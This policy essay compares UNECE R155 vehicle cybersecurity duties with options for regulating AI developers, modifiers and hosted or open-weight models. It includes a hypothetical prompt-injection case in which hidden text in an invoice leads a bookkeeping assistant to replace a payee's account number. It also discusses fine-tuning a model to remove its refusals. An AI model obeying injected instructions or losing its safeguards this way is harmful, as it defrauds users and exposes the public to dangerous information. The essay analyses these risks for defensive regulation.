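GlobalAutoRegs' *EV and Hydrogen Fuel-Cell Vehicle Retrofits* reports that industry associations for vehicle manufacturers and suppliers objected, arguing that a management system covers the whole company and that manufacturers typically obtain approvals from several authorities. They wanted authorities to remain free to accept each other's certificates and proposed rules for exchanging information when two authorities are involved. They also suggested a common approach to management systems that would consider mutual recognition. In September 2025, several delegations had already opposed automatic recognition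 of certificates, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The industry's concern about cost is reasonable. If each audit took 50 working days of staff time, as in Italy, four authorities would spend 200 working days examining largely the same processes. But exchanging information voluntarily wouldn't settle which authority must act on a poor report. R155 could instead require manufacturers to report to the authority that issued the certificate, and require that authority to forward each report to every authority that has approved one of the manufacturer's vehicle types.

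### Several regulators and one model

AI regulators face this problem without a treaty on mutual recognition. From January 2027, if thieves stole a model's weights and used the model in an attack that killed somebody, the developer could have 72 hours to report this in New York and 15 days in California. If it had also signed the EU's Code, it would have five days to report the theft and ten to report the death, and three regulators would ask similar questions about the same model.

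Regulators in different countries could agree on one reporting form and choose a lead regulator to check the technical facts. The others would receive its test results but keep their own legal powers. This would be easier to negotiate than mutual recognition, because no country would have to accept another's decision.

The other regulators would need fewer specialists than the lead, an arrangement with a precedent in vehicle law. When Switzerland asked about the draft of Regulation No. 185, the United Kingdom explained that the expertise requirements apply only to authorities that grant approvals, not to those that receive them. The other AI regulators should still test the version sold in their own country, since a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language.

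To check a developer's report, the lead regulator would need access to:

- the version of the model that the report describes, and earlier versions for comparison
- the logs behind the figures, with protection for users' privacy
- the employees who ranked the vulnerabilities and tested the fixes
- a secure system for storing details of attacks that still work

The regulator could need fairly few staff. Suppose 15 developers each send four reports a year, making 60 reports, and each report takes ten days of staff time to read and discuss. If the regulator also retests five fixes per report, at three days each, the total is 60 × (10 + 15) = 1,500 days, or seven to eight full-time staff working 200 days a year. Investigating major incidents would take extra people, but a unit like the EU's, with 36 staff, could manage the routine work.

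Finding qualified people may be harder than paying for them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands proposed an audited management system for AI in vehicles in October 2026, covering model development, changes and monitoring during use. If the UN adopts it, vehicle authorities will be looking for many of the same specialists as AI regulators.

### Has R155 reduced attacks?

No public study appears to show that R155 has reduced attacks on cars or the losses they cause. Older models were withdrawn in 2024, and recorded vulnerabilities have fallen since 2019, but neither is a measure of attacks.

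Between July 2022 and July 2024, the EU required new vehicle types to meet R155 but let older types stay on sale without it. Researchers could compare the number of successful attacks per 100,000 cars in the two groups. They would have to adjust for connectivity, because newer types often have more connected functions to attack.

Most of the data for such a study would come from the manufacturers' logs and yearly reports, which outsiders cannot see. Insurers' records of electronic car theft could supply some of the missing data, since owners file claims for stolen cars whether or not the manufacturer noticed the attack.

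An AI regulator could avoid this problem by collecting a year of data before the duty begins and letting independent researchers evaluate the results. Otherwise, nobody may know after five years whether the reports have made the models safer.

### Confidentiality or publication

R155 doesn't require anyone to publish the yearly reports. If an application for approval includes a company's know-how, the company must give the authority enough information to do its checks, and the authority must keep that information confidential (3.2.2). The public therefore cannot easily find out how many attacks manufacturers report, how often authorities demand a remedy, or whether some authorities are more lenient than others.

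Secrecy is clearly justified for flaws that attackers can still exploit. If the manufacturer in the earlier example published the details with the patch, attackers could still use them against half the fleet a month later. Reports may also contain trade secrets and personal data, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation pointed out about the global rule. And companies may write less frankly if competitors and lawyers will read their reports.

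NHTSA's experience suggests that the last concern is manageable. The agency publishes its crash data every month after removing personal data and information that companies claim is confidential. It told companies in advance which details it would not keep secret, and it has still received thousands of reports since 2021. But most serious crashes have witnesses or a police record, so a company that hides one risks exposure, whereas a vulnerability may be known only to the company and the person who found it. NHTSA's experience therefore supports publishing incidents more strongly than it supports publishing unfixed flaws.

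Much of the information that outsiders need would not help an attacker. A regulator could promptly publish the following for each developer:

- the number of vulnerabilities with a risk value of 4 or 5
- the median time to the first protective measure and to the main fix
- the share of fixes that failed a later test
- the number of remedies that the regulator demanded

A car manufacturer could publish the technical details later, once most of the fleet has the patch. Under the same rule, an AI developer might never publish them, because a jailbreak is rarely fixed completely. The law should therefore set a deadline, such as one year after the report, and require the regulator to give reasons for any extension. Instructions that would help somebody build a weapon should stay secret, but the attack's success rate could still be public.

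California's yearly summaries will give much less information. SB 53 requires them to be anonymised and aggregated, so readers won't learn which developers had incidents or how quickly each responded.

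## Dividing responsibility among suppliers, modifiers and operators

A car contains parts and software from many companies, and other companies may add devices to it or run it as part of a taxi service. R155 makes the vehicle manufacturer responsible for the security of the whole car, so the manufacturer needs to know about flaws in other companies' products, but it often isn't told. AI products usually involve a chain of companies too, but it is less clear which of them should take the manufacturer's role.

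### The manufacturer and its suppliers

Under UNECE's text, only the vehicle manufacturer or its representative can apply for the type approval (3.1) and the security certificate (6.2). Suppliers hold neither, so the authority has nothing to withdraw from them. Instead, the manufacturer must show how its security management system handles dependencies on contracted suppliers, service providers and its own sub-organisations (7.2.2.5). It must also identify and manage supplier-related risks for each vehicle type (7.3.2). Before granting approval, the authority checks whether the manufacturer has collected and verified the necessary information through the supply chain (5.1.1).

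R155 doesn't explain why it makes the manufacturer responsible, but there are good reasons to do so. The manufacturer selects the parts and decides how they connect, so it is best placed to judge how a flaw in a Bluetooth chip could affect the brakes. A chip maker may not know which cars contain its product. The authority also has a single company to question and a single approval to withdraw. The drawback is that a supplier's duty to warn the manufacturer depends on the contract between them, and some warnings have to pass through several companies, with a separate contract at each step.

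### PerfektBlue: a patch that did not arrive

OpenSynergy's BlueSDK software provides Bluetooth in the infotainment systems of many cars. The security firm PCA Cyber Security found four flaws in it and named them PerfektBlue. An attacker whose device had paired with the car could use them to run code on the infotainment system, track the car, record sound and read the phone book.

The timeline comes mainly from Paganini's *PerfektBlue Bluetooth attack allows hacking infotainment systems of Mercedes, Volkswagen, and Skoda* (2025). OpenSynergy's *PerfektBlue* confirms when the patches went out, heise online's *PerfektBlue* gives Mercedes-Benz's account, and Vulners' *CVE-2024-45431* lists the database dates for one of the flaws.

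| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | PCA reports the flaws to OpenSynergy |
| 15 July 2024 | OpenSynergy confirms them and starts work on patches |
| September 2024 | OpenSynergy supplies the patches to its customers |
| November 2024 | Security researchers contact Mercedes-Benz |
| Early June 2025 | PCA confirms that the flaws affect models from another carmaker, which it doesn't name, and alerts that company |
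| 23 June 2025 | The unnamed carmaker says that it has received no official notification or patch through its supply chain |
| 7 July 2025 | PCA publishes its findings |
| 12 September 2025 | One of the flaws appears in the main public database, CVE |
| 3 October 2025 | The same flaw appears in the EU's database |

OpenSynergy took about four months to produce the patches, but about nine months later they still hadn't reached the unnamed carmaker. The public accounts don't identify the company where the patches stopped. Buyers can modify BlueSDK to fit their own systems, so they may have to adapt each patch before passing it on.

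The carmaker learned of the flaws from the researchers. Its own monitoring of public sources probably could not have found them earlier, because PCA had not yet published anything. Even the later database entries were hard to use. GCVE's *CVE-2024-45433* names BlueSDK in its description but lists the vendor and product only as "n/a", so software that compares those fields with a carmaker's parts list would find no match.

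The danger to drivers was probably modest. The carmakers' systems require the driver to accept a pairing request first, so heise online rated the danger much lower than the researchers did. Volkswagen said an attacker could not reach the steering or brakes, but heise online doubted this because known attacks on cars have often begun in the infotainment system. Still, a fix for a more serious flaw in BlueSDK would have had to pass through the same companies.

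Other warnings have stalled at different points. In June 2024, the Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports vulnerabilities, told a vendor about a flaw in the Bluetooth software of a chip inside an infotainment unit. The flaw let a nearby attacker disable the unit. The vendor replied in October that a third party would not fix it, according to the Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Harman Becker MGU21 Bluetooth Improper Input Validation Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2025). With Apple's CarPlay, the delay was with the carmakers, most of which had still not adopted the patches for one flaw by September 2025, according to Gülen's *Apple CarPlay vulnerability leaves vehicles exposed due to slow patch adoption* (2025).

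### Products outside the manufacturer's contracts

Chargers, dashcams and trackers can also affect a car, but their makers often have no contract with its manufacturer. Medam classified 75 products in and around cars by the EU rules that apply to them. The main count follows Medam's preferred reading of the law, and a second count follows an alternative reading that the texts do not rule out.

| Legal position | Main count | Second count |
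|---|---|---|
| Part of the approved vehicle or its manufacturer's security management | 11 | 11 |
| Under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) | 47 | 25 |
| Under other rules | 1 | 1 |
| Boundary: different rules for different functions | 1 | 1 |
| Boundary: outside both the CRA and compulsory R155 | 3 | 25 |
| Boundary: public facts insufficient | 12 | 12 |

In the main count, 16 products are on the boundary between regimes, and three of them fall under neither the CRA nor compulsory R155. Zero's electric motorcycles are one example. The CRA excludes them on the ground that R155 offers equivalent protection, but R155 becomes compulsory for new motorcycle types only in December 2027.

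The second count depends on UN Regulation No. 10, which covers electromagnetic compatibility. This regulation allows the maker of an electronic device, such as a dashcam, to get the device approved as a vehicle component. If that option alone makes the dashcam a component, the CRA no longer applies to it. R155 doesn't apply either, because the dashcam isn't part of an approved vehicle type. On this reading, 22 aftermarket devices move out of the CRA's scope, and a third of the sample is outside both regimes.

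Of the 47 products under the CRA in the main count, 28 can reach a vehicle but don't appear in any carmaker's risk assessment. Outside companies make 26 of these, and none of those companies has a contract that gives it a way to warn a carmaker. The law doesn't require them to warn one either. Under the CRA, a maker must report to the authorities and warn the product's users, but a carmaker isn't a user of, for example, a tracker that its customer bought.

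The MiCODUS MV720, one such tracker, can cut a car's fuel supply remotely and had a master password written into its software. Researchers began trying to reach the maker in September 2021, and the US cybersecurity agency published a warning in July 2022. A carmaker that read the warning would probably not have known which of its cars contained the device. Medam suggests that carmakers keep records for whole categories of owner-fitted devices, so that a warning about any tracker at least reaches an analyst.

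The counts are less certain than the finding about the missing duty. Medam devised the classification and applied it without a second person to check the results. The sample comes from public vulnerability records and a hacking competition, and only five products had a confirmed EU market, so the percentages are weak evidence about the market as a whole. The finding about the missing duty rests on the text of the laws and would hold even if many products were reclassified.

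### Modifiers and operators

Dealers can also change a car after it leaves the manufacturer. US dealers fitted anti-theft systems that left two million cars at higher risk of theft, according to UC San Diego's *2 million cars with anti theft systems installed by dealers*. Removing a system means opening the dashboard and cutting wires that connect to the car's computers and ignition. Acrisure, the maker of one system, has released a firmware update.

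UN experts are working on rules for such add-ons. Under a British concept from April 2026, the maker of an add-on unit could obtain its own R155 approval and would need a security management system. The plan also requires data-sharing agreements, and the maker would have to tell the vehicle manufacturer when support for the unit ends, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A formal draft is due in January 2027.

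Operators of automated vehicles, such as robotaxi companies, pose a different problem because they are the manufacturer's customers. The UN rules for automated driving will let an operator switch off the driving system remotely. If attackers took over the operator's computers, they could send the same command to its vehicles. R155 requires manufacturers to manage supplier-related risks but doesn't define how to manage risks from customers, according to a British presentation from April 2026 summarised by GlobalAutoRegs.

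The United Kingdom proposed adding operator risks to the threats and mitigations in Annex 5. Manufacturers would have to identify these risks, tell operators about them and specify minimum security controls for the workstations that communicate with the vehicles. This duty is fairly light because the proposal doesn't make the manufacturer responsible for the operator's security. An operator that ignored the advice would not lose any approval under R155.

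### One flaw in an AI supply chain

Suppose a small business uses a bookkeeping assistant that reads invoices and prepares payments. An application firm built the assistant on another company's model, which runs on a cloud host's servers. A tool provider supplies the software that extracts text from invoices and sends payments to the bank. An attacker emails an invoice containing hidden instructions to replace the payee's account number, and the model follows them.

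The last column of the table covers EU product and AI rules and leaves out contracts.

| Party | What it can see | What it can fix | Whom it must tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Perhaps nothing, if the cloud host keeps the traffic | The model's tendency to obey hidden text, at least partly | Application firms, but only through general documentation |
| Cloud host | The traffic, if its contracts allow it to look | It can add a filter or switch to a safer version | Probably nobody |
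| Application firm | The invoice, the model's answer and the payment order | It can require confirmation of every new account number | The authorities and users, if the CRA covers its product and attackers are exploiting a flaw in it |
| Tool provider | The invoice and a valid payment order | It can remove hidden text and block unknown payees | The same, for its own product |
| User | A missing payment, perhaps weeks later | It can check account numbers by hand | Nobody |

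The application firm can see the attack best and can act within hours. But other assistants built on the same model may have the same weakness, and only the developer, which may never hear of the attack, can reduce it for all of them. From December 2027, the CRA will require product makers to report a vulnerability in a component to whoever maintains that component. It isn't clear that a model running on somebody else's servers counts as a component.

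According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must give firms that build on their models up-to-date documentation of the models' capabilities and limitations. A developer could meet this duty by stating that the model may follow instructions hidden in documents, but that would not tell the firm that criminals had begun using a particular method against invoices.

The attack would probably not count as a serious incident under the AI Act either. All five parties could therefore comply with these rules while the same attack continued against other customers.

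### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act places most duties for general-purpose models on the provider, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act doesn't settle what happens when someone else modifies the model, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which identify a model by its pre-training run, address this question.

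According to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is whether the modification uses more than a third of the model's original training compute. If the modifier cannot find out the original figure, the guidelines use fixed thresholds instead. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives these as a third of 10²³ operations for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models.

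A modifier whose changes exceed the threshold normally has to document only those changes and the new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified one presumably does too, so the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and mitigate the risks.

Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and someone else fine-tunes it with 10²⁰ so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. The fine-tuning adds no knowledge, but the model now gives anyone who asks the information it already contained about weapons or fraud. The compute test would not count this change as significant, because its threshold is 10²⁵ operations, 100,000 times more than the fine-tuning used.

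Orrick describes the compute figure as only one possible criterion, so the Commission could still argue that the fine-tune significantly changed the model's systemic risk. But the Commission's FAQ presents the one-third threshold as the case in which modifiers become providers. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The modifier may also fall outside the rules. The European Commission (2025) quotes the Act's definition of making a model available, which covers free models but only when they are supplied as part of a commercial activity. A hobbyist who uploads the model anonymously may not meet that condition.

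Responsibility is unclear below the threshold. Orrick infers that it stays with the original provider unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. The modifier has no legal duty to tell the provider about its changes, so the provider could be responsible for a version it has never seen. This matters more now that the rules are enforceable. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026.

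A good argument for a high threshold is that most fine-tuning is harmless, and a firm that adapts a model to write insurance letters should not need a safety department like a frontier developer's. But a small modification can undo the original developer's safety work. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) warned in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that modifiers who compromise safety features can make rules for the original developers ineffective.

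Under the UN's draft guidance on transformed vehicles, by contrast, a transformation needs a new approval unless clear evidence shows that the original one remains valid, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Changes that matter for cyber security include added electronic systems and unsuitable connections to the car's interfaces, however cheap they are. A related proposal would exempt equipment with negligible risk.

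AI law could adopt a milder version, in which anyone who distributes a modified model or offers it as a service would repeat a short set of the original developer's safety tests. If the modified model refuses far fewer dangerous requests than the original, the modifier would have to restore the safeguards or take on the provider's duties for that change. The insurance firm would run the tests once and keep the results. Such a rule would be effective against identifiable companies, but hardly against anonymous uploaders.

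### Is one responsible party enough for a hosted model?

Making one party responsible works well when the model developer also sells the finished product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The developer controls the weights, system prompt, filters and tools, much as a carmaker controls the design of a car. It can still buy cloud services from others and manage them by contract. The EU's Code of Practice also requires signatories to assign responsibility internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

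The carmaker arrangement works badly for AI when one firm develops the model and another builds the product. The firm building the product looks most like the carmaker because it combines the parts and deals with the customer. But it can't change the model's weights, and it may have only ten employees. A carmaker can often make a supplier accept audits as a condition of the contract, but a firm that small can't demand the same of a model developer like Google.

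Making the model developer responsible for everything would be no better. In the bookkeeping assistant's case, the developer doesn't decide whether payments need confirmation and may not know that the assistant can make payments at all. To protect itself, the developer might forbid customers to connect any tool that could cause serious harm.

A law should therefore divide the duty according to what each company controls. The application firm, which offers the service, would receive reports from users, restrict the affected function and warn the other companies. The model developer would deal with weaknesses in the model itself, including jailbreaks that work across many customers' products. If an attack makes the model replace the account number on an invoice, for example, the developer could repeat it with simulated tools and without the application firm's system prompt. If the attack still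 works, the developer should fix the model. The application firm should fix its product in either case, because it let the model change a payee without anyone's approval.

Users would still need one company to complain to, and the regulator would need one to contact first. The firm that offers the service should be that company in both cases. It should remain responsible after forwarding a report to the developer, since it can restrict the affected function while the developer investigates.

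The British proposal for automated vehicles suggests a way to handle risks from customers. A model developer would specify minimum controls, such as confirmation by a person, for products that can spend money or send messages. Unlike the vehicle proposal, an AI rule could require customers to follow these controls. The developer of a hosted model can also cut off access for customers that don't comply.

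### Bills of materials and disclosure clauses

A software bill of materials lists the components in a product, so its maker can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. The CRA will require one for new products from December 2027, but the list need only include top-level components, so a vulnerable library inside one of them may not appear. Medam also points out that the maker doesn't have to give the list to anyone who builds on its product or connects to it.

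A complete list would not have solved the PerfektBlue problem by itself. The unnamed carmaker could have looked up BlueSDK and found the affected models, but only after being told that BlueSDK had a flaw, and it went nine months without that warning.

Bills of materials for AI would help in a similar way. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, already have fields for models and datasets. A useful bill for the bookkeeping assistant would name the original model and its exact version, any later fine-tuning, the filters and the connected tools. If each assessed configuration of the model had an identifier, as proposed earlier for updates, the bill could include it.

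Such a list can show only that a product may have inherited a flaw. In ordinary software, a product with the vulnerable version of a library usually contains the faulty code, but fine-tuning a model may weaken a jailbreak, leave it unchanged or make it more effective. The application firm would therefore have to test its own product, and it would need either the attack itself or someone else to run the test for it.

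Contracts can provide for some of this. Orrick recommends that developers require modifiers to report their changes, accept audits and reimburse fines that they cause. These clauses mainly protect the developer. Medam's proposed minimum for vehicle contracts goes in both directions and includes:

- warnings before a flaw becomes public
- the supplier's bill of materials
- evidence that attackers are using a flaw
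- joint decisions on who will act
- the date on which support ends

All of these would suit a contract between a model developer and an application firm, although Medam hasn't tested them even for cars. Open-weight models are harder to cover because their users accept a licence without negotiating it. Orrick warns that developers who add licence conditions could lose the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models, though the Commission accepts some narrow safety terms. That risk is smaller for developers of the most capable models, which don't qualify for these exemptions.

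Contracts alone would leave the same gap as in vehicle law. A short statutory duty for every company in the chain would be better. A company that confirms a serious flaw would have to warn the maker of the affected component and its own direct business customers within, say, three days. Each recipient would have the same period to pass the warning on. With three companies between the discoverer and the last recipient, the warning would take at most 12 days. EU data protection law already requires a company that processes personal data for another to inform it of a breach without undue delay.

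The main objection to these warnings is that a popular model has thousands of business customers, and one of them could publish or use a jailbreak before it is fixed. The first warning should therefore name the affected versions and the function to restrict, without describing the attack. For the invoice attack, the developer would only need to tell application firms to require confirmation of new account numbers. It could then test customers' products itself, or share the attack with a few firms that need it to check their own fixes.

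## Deciding how long the duty lasts

Under R155, a manufacturer's duties continue after it stops building a vehicle type. Its security management system must cover a post-production phase (7.2.2.1), which ends only when no vehicle of that type is still in operation (2.7). German carmakers want an earlier end, and regulators haven't settled what happens if the manufacturer ceases to exist before the phase ends. An equivalent rule would be hard to apply to some AI models, because nobody could tell when the last copy was gone.

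### Until the last car is off the road

When a manufacturer stops producing a type, it must inform the authority, which sends the other countries a form marked "PRODUCTION DISCONTINUED" (11.1). UNECE's text has no similar notice for the end of the post-production phase and doesn't make anyone responsible for counting the remaining cars. Registration records would help with the count, but owners also export cars or store them for decades before restoring them.

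A few remaining cars can therefore prolong the duty by decades. If 15% of the remaining cars left the road each year, a fleet of a million would shrink to 5% after about 18 years and to a single car after about 85. The approval files may be gone long before then, because they must be kept for only ten years after production ends. Engineers might then have to judge a new vulnerability without the original risk assessment.

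The authority also has less leverage once a vehicle type goes out of production, because withdrawing the type's approval no longer stops any sales. The authority can still threaten to withdraw the manufacturer's certificate, but this works only while the company wants to sell other cars.

### The dispute over an end date

The German carmakers' association VDA, which represents more than 620 manufacturers and suppliers, argues in *End of Cybersecurity-Support (EoCSS)* (VDA, November 2025) that manufacturers cannot in practice provide support until the last car is gone. They must choose a car's hardware before they know which attacks it will face, and after production ends they may be unable to add the defences it needs. Suppliers of development tools and standard software offer support only for a limited time, as do open-source projects. Keeping old tools in use also ties up scarce specialists.

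VDA wants R155 to include an end of cybersecurity support, a date after which the manufacturer no longer actively looks for and fixes vulnerabilities. Manufacturers would set this date for each vehicle type and could set different dates for its components. VDA gives three example categories:

| Category | Components |
|---|---|
| A | Those that affect driving, especially safety, environmental protection or theft protection |
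| B | Those with online interfaces, such as Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or 5G |
| C | Those that don't need their online functions, plus mobile services and apps |

VDA's *Einführung eines "End of Cybersecurity Supports (EoCSS)" in die UN ECE R155* (2025) calls for an end date for cybersecurity support. Until that date, manufacturers would search vulnerability databases, assess what they found, and respond to complaints from customers, dealers and authorities. The database work and the complaint handling could last for different periods. Afterwards, only the general duty to observe products on the market would remain. According to the paper, VDA sent its demand to the German transport ministry on 7 January 2026 and wants European and national approval law to adopt it too.

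There is some precedent for limiting how long the duty lasts. ISO/SAE 21434 uses the concept of an end of support. A December 2024 draft standard for agricultural and earth-moving machinery goes further by specifying that manufacturers "shall" monitor and handle vulnerabilities until support ends and "may" do so afterwards.

The motoring club ADAC and seven trade associations rejected the idea in *Cybersecurity im Fahrzeugbestand sichern* (ADAC and others, April 2026), a reply to a later VDA paper. They argue that ending support would in effect end the car's life, that owners would bear the loss in value, and that manufacturers could push sound cars off the road by refusing to update them. The associations regard protection against attacks as part of both the car's approval and its continuing permission to be on the road. Several of them represent repair shops and parts dealers, who earn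 money from older cars, much as VDA's members earn money from new ones.

ADAC and its allies are right that manufacturers shouldn't choose the date alone. But they don't answer VDA's point that an old control unit may lack the memory or computing power for a new defence.

The UN's interpretation document, which VDA quotes, allows a security management system to include procedures for the end of support, and mentions that non-mandatory functions could be disconnected. Switching off a vulnerable app connection could count as a mitigation under R155. The duty is therefore more feasible than VDA suggests, although the owner loses a feature they paid for.

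VDA's proposal is also wrong to end monitoring first. The main difficulty with an old car is repairing it, whereas much of the monitoring can continue alongside that of newer models that share its suppliers. A manufacturer that finds a flaw it can't repair can still warn owners or disconnect the affected system.

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) takes a middle course. From December 2027, manufacturers of the products it covers must handle vulnerabilities for a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product. The minimum is five years unless the product has a shorter expected life, and buyers must be able to see the end date when they buy. A similar rule for cars could set minimum periods for VDA's categories B and C. For category A, the duty could last until fewer than, say, 5% of the cars remained registered.

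### Germany's questions to the UN

According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany asked the UN working party on 21 May 2026, in *Request for guidance on vehicle compliance after the end of production*, what legal basis UN regulations have for duties that continue after production, and which authority those duties are directed at. The second question matters because an approval authority mainly decides on applications, and in many countries a different body deals with cars already in use. Germany also asked how vehicles can stay safe when their manufacturer has ceased operations.

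No answer appears to be public. In the report of the working party's September session, as reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, the passages on R155 cover the regulation's scope, transformed vehicles and software identification. Regulators continue to propose long-lasting duties. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany and the United Kingdom themselves proposed at the May session that makers of automated lane-keeping systems prove at least every three years that their safety management still complies, with processes that cover the whole product lifecycle.

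End dates have also come up for add-on devices. In April, Japan asked for clarification of an "end of support period" in the British concept for approving such devices separately. A car could therefore contain an approved device with an end date, even though the manufacturer's duty for the car itself had none.

### What became of Fisker's software

Fisker, an American maker of electric cars, went bankrupt in 2024. Its only model, the Ocean, reached European customers in 2023, so it presumably needed R155 approval there. The liquidation plan took effect on 17 October 2024, according to Davis Polk's *Fisker confirms and consummates chapter 11 plan*. Fisker sold its remaining stock of about 3,300 cars to American Lease, a New York company that leases cars to rideshare drivers.

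The software was harder to transfer than the cars. InsideEVs reported that American Lease told the court Fisker could not move the vehicles' data to a server that Fisker didn't own. Over-the-air updates, remote diagnostics and the phone app would stop working without the data. According to Electrek, American Lease paid an extra $2.5 million for access to the source code and cloud services, and agreed to extend the services to private owners through their association. The deal was supposed to give them five years of connection, InsideEVs reported.

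It soon collapsed. EV Magazine's *When the Server Goes Dark* reports that American Lease wanted the association to pay 58% of the operating costs, which the association could not afford. Owners lost their remote connection, and a critical software recall could not reach their cars.

At least one other recall was completed. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V404* (2026) covers 6,864 cars that could lose drive power. Only 2,893 had received the remedy by the third quarter of 2024, but all had it a year later. Fisker accepted requests for recall repairs and reimbursement until 30 June 2026. A company in liquidation can evidently fix known defects, but it won't keep staff to look for new ones.

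Owners and suppliers now do some of the work. The Fisker Owners Association's *Buying a Fisker Ocean in 2026* (2026) describes an update for the key system and new hardware that adds phone integration and remote commands. It also warns that the cars have no warranty or dealer network and that manufacturing flaws have left some unusable. According to Electrek, the owners have concentrated on infotainment, connectivity and diagnostics because Magna and other suppliers developed the core driving software. R155 gives an owners' association no role in this work. Carscoops' *Fisker Owners In Sweden Are Finally Getting A Payout After Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Swedish owners are to receive much less than they claimed.

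A law could require a manufacturer to deposit its source code, development tools and signing keys with a trustee, who would release them to a successor if the manufacturer failed. The Fisker case suggests that the law should also require the manufacturer to demonstrate that its cloud services can run on somebody else's servers, and to set aside money to pay for that.

Such a fund would cost small manufacturers the most per car. Ten specialists at €150,000 a year each would cost €22.5 million over 15 years. That is €22.50 per car for a fleet of a million, but €2,250 per car for a fleet of 10,000.

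AI developers can also fail, and their creditors may want to sell the model weights. A buyer could acquire a dangerous model without the staff, filters or monitoring that made it acceptable. An AI law should therefore require any buyer of a frontier model's weights to take on the developer's duties before receiving the weights.

### A weakness that could outlast the hardware

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced the kind of discovery that worries VDA. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are meant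 to resist quantum computers. Both companies will finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than planned.

Only a few people know whether the discovery affects cars. But cars rely on cryptography to check that updates are genuine, and their hardware may stay in use for 20 years. R155 lists "already or soon to be deprecated cryptographic algorithms" as a threat (Annex 5, item 26.3) and requires manufacturers to justify cryptographic modules that depart from consensus standards (7.3.8). Neither provision helps much if an algorithm met every standard at approval and someone finds a flaw in it ten years later.

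If the car uses the weak algorithm to verify updates, the manufacturer has to replace it with an update that the car verifies using that same algorithm. This is safe only if the update arrives before attackers can forge one. Some chips have the check built permanently into hardware, and others may lack the memory for a replacement. The smallest signatures in ML-DSA, one of the post-quantum standards, are 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older scheme.

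Ending support would make this worse, because cars past their support date might never get the replacement while it was still safe to send. A better lesson is to require new vehicle types to have spare memory and a way to change algorithms. For cars that cannot change algorithms, the manufacturer could close the remote update route and install software only in workshops, with a separate check that the file is genuine.

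### Retiring a hosted model

The duty can have a much clearer end point for a hosted model. Once the developer switches it off, no user has a copy left to jailbreak. If a cloud company also runs the model, the duty should last until that service ends too.

AI developers already retire models routinely. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its programming interface, and did so three months later. Consumers may get less warning. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but given ChatGPT's size, that was probably hundreds of thousands of people.

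Businesses that depend on a particular version of a model have to test its replacement, because small differences can break their products. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) reports that the share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% in the March 2023 version to 10% in the June version, largely because the newer version put formatting marks around the code. A programmer can remove these marks in minutes, but an application that passes the code straight to another program would fail. A hospital that has spent four months validating a system cannot repeat the work within a 60-day notice period.

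An AI law could require developers to give customers six months' notice before an ordinary retirement, and to keep fully monitoring and repairing the model until its last day. Developers should still be able to withdraw a dangerous model at once, because the notice period would otherwise keep a known vulnerability in use.

The duty to protect a model's weights should continue after the model is switched off, because stored weights can be stolen. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. The main exception is for models less capable than one that anyone can already download.

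### Models inside long-lived products

A model built into a car, a medical device or a toy has to last as long as the product does. If the product contains its own copy, a safer successor may need more memory than the device has, which is the problem VDA describes. If the product connects to a hosted model, the provider will probably withdraw the model while the product is still in use. A car used for 15 years would need ten models if each lasted 18 months, and under R156 the manufacturer would have to assess each replacement.

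Embodied, an American company, sold Moxie, a $799 companion robot for children that relied on a language model in the cloud for its conversations. When the company ran out of money in late 2024, it warned parents that the robots would soon stop working. It later released software that lets owners run the service on their own computers. Owners with the necessary skills could keep their robots working, but parents became responsible for the safeguards.

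The product maker should carry the duty here, since it chose the model and told customers how long the product would last. It should have to get a contract that guarantees notice of the model's retirement, and to make a product that still performs its basic functions without the model. The CRA's support period will cover part of this because it applies to a product's components, although a hosted model may not count as a component.

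### Open weights have no last copy

R155's end point makes no sense for an open-weight model. Copies of a file aren't registered the way cars are, so a duty that lasted until the last copy disappeared would never end. Download figures don't help much. In 2025, Hugging Face still recorded millions of downloads a month of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, but many of these were probably automated systems fetching the same file again. A single download can also supply any number of further copies.

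The copies send no data back, so the developer learns of attacks only from outside reports. It also cannot recall the copies. When the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, Meta asked websites to remove them, but people kept sharing the files directly with each other.

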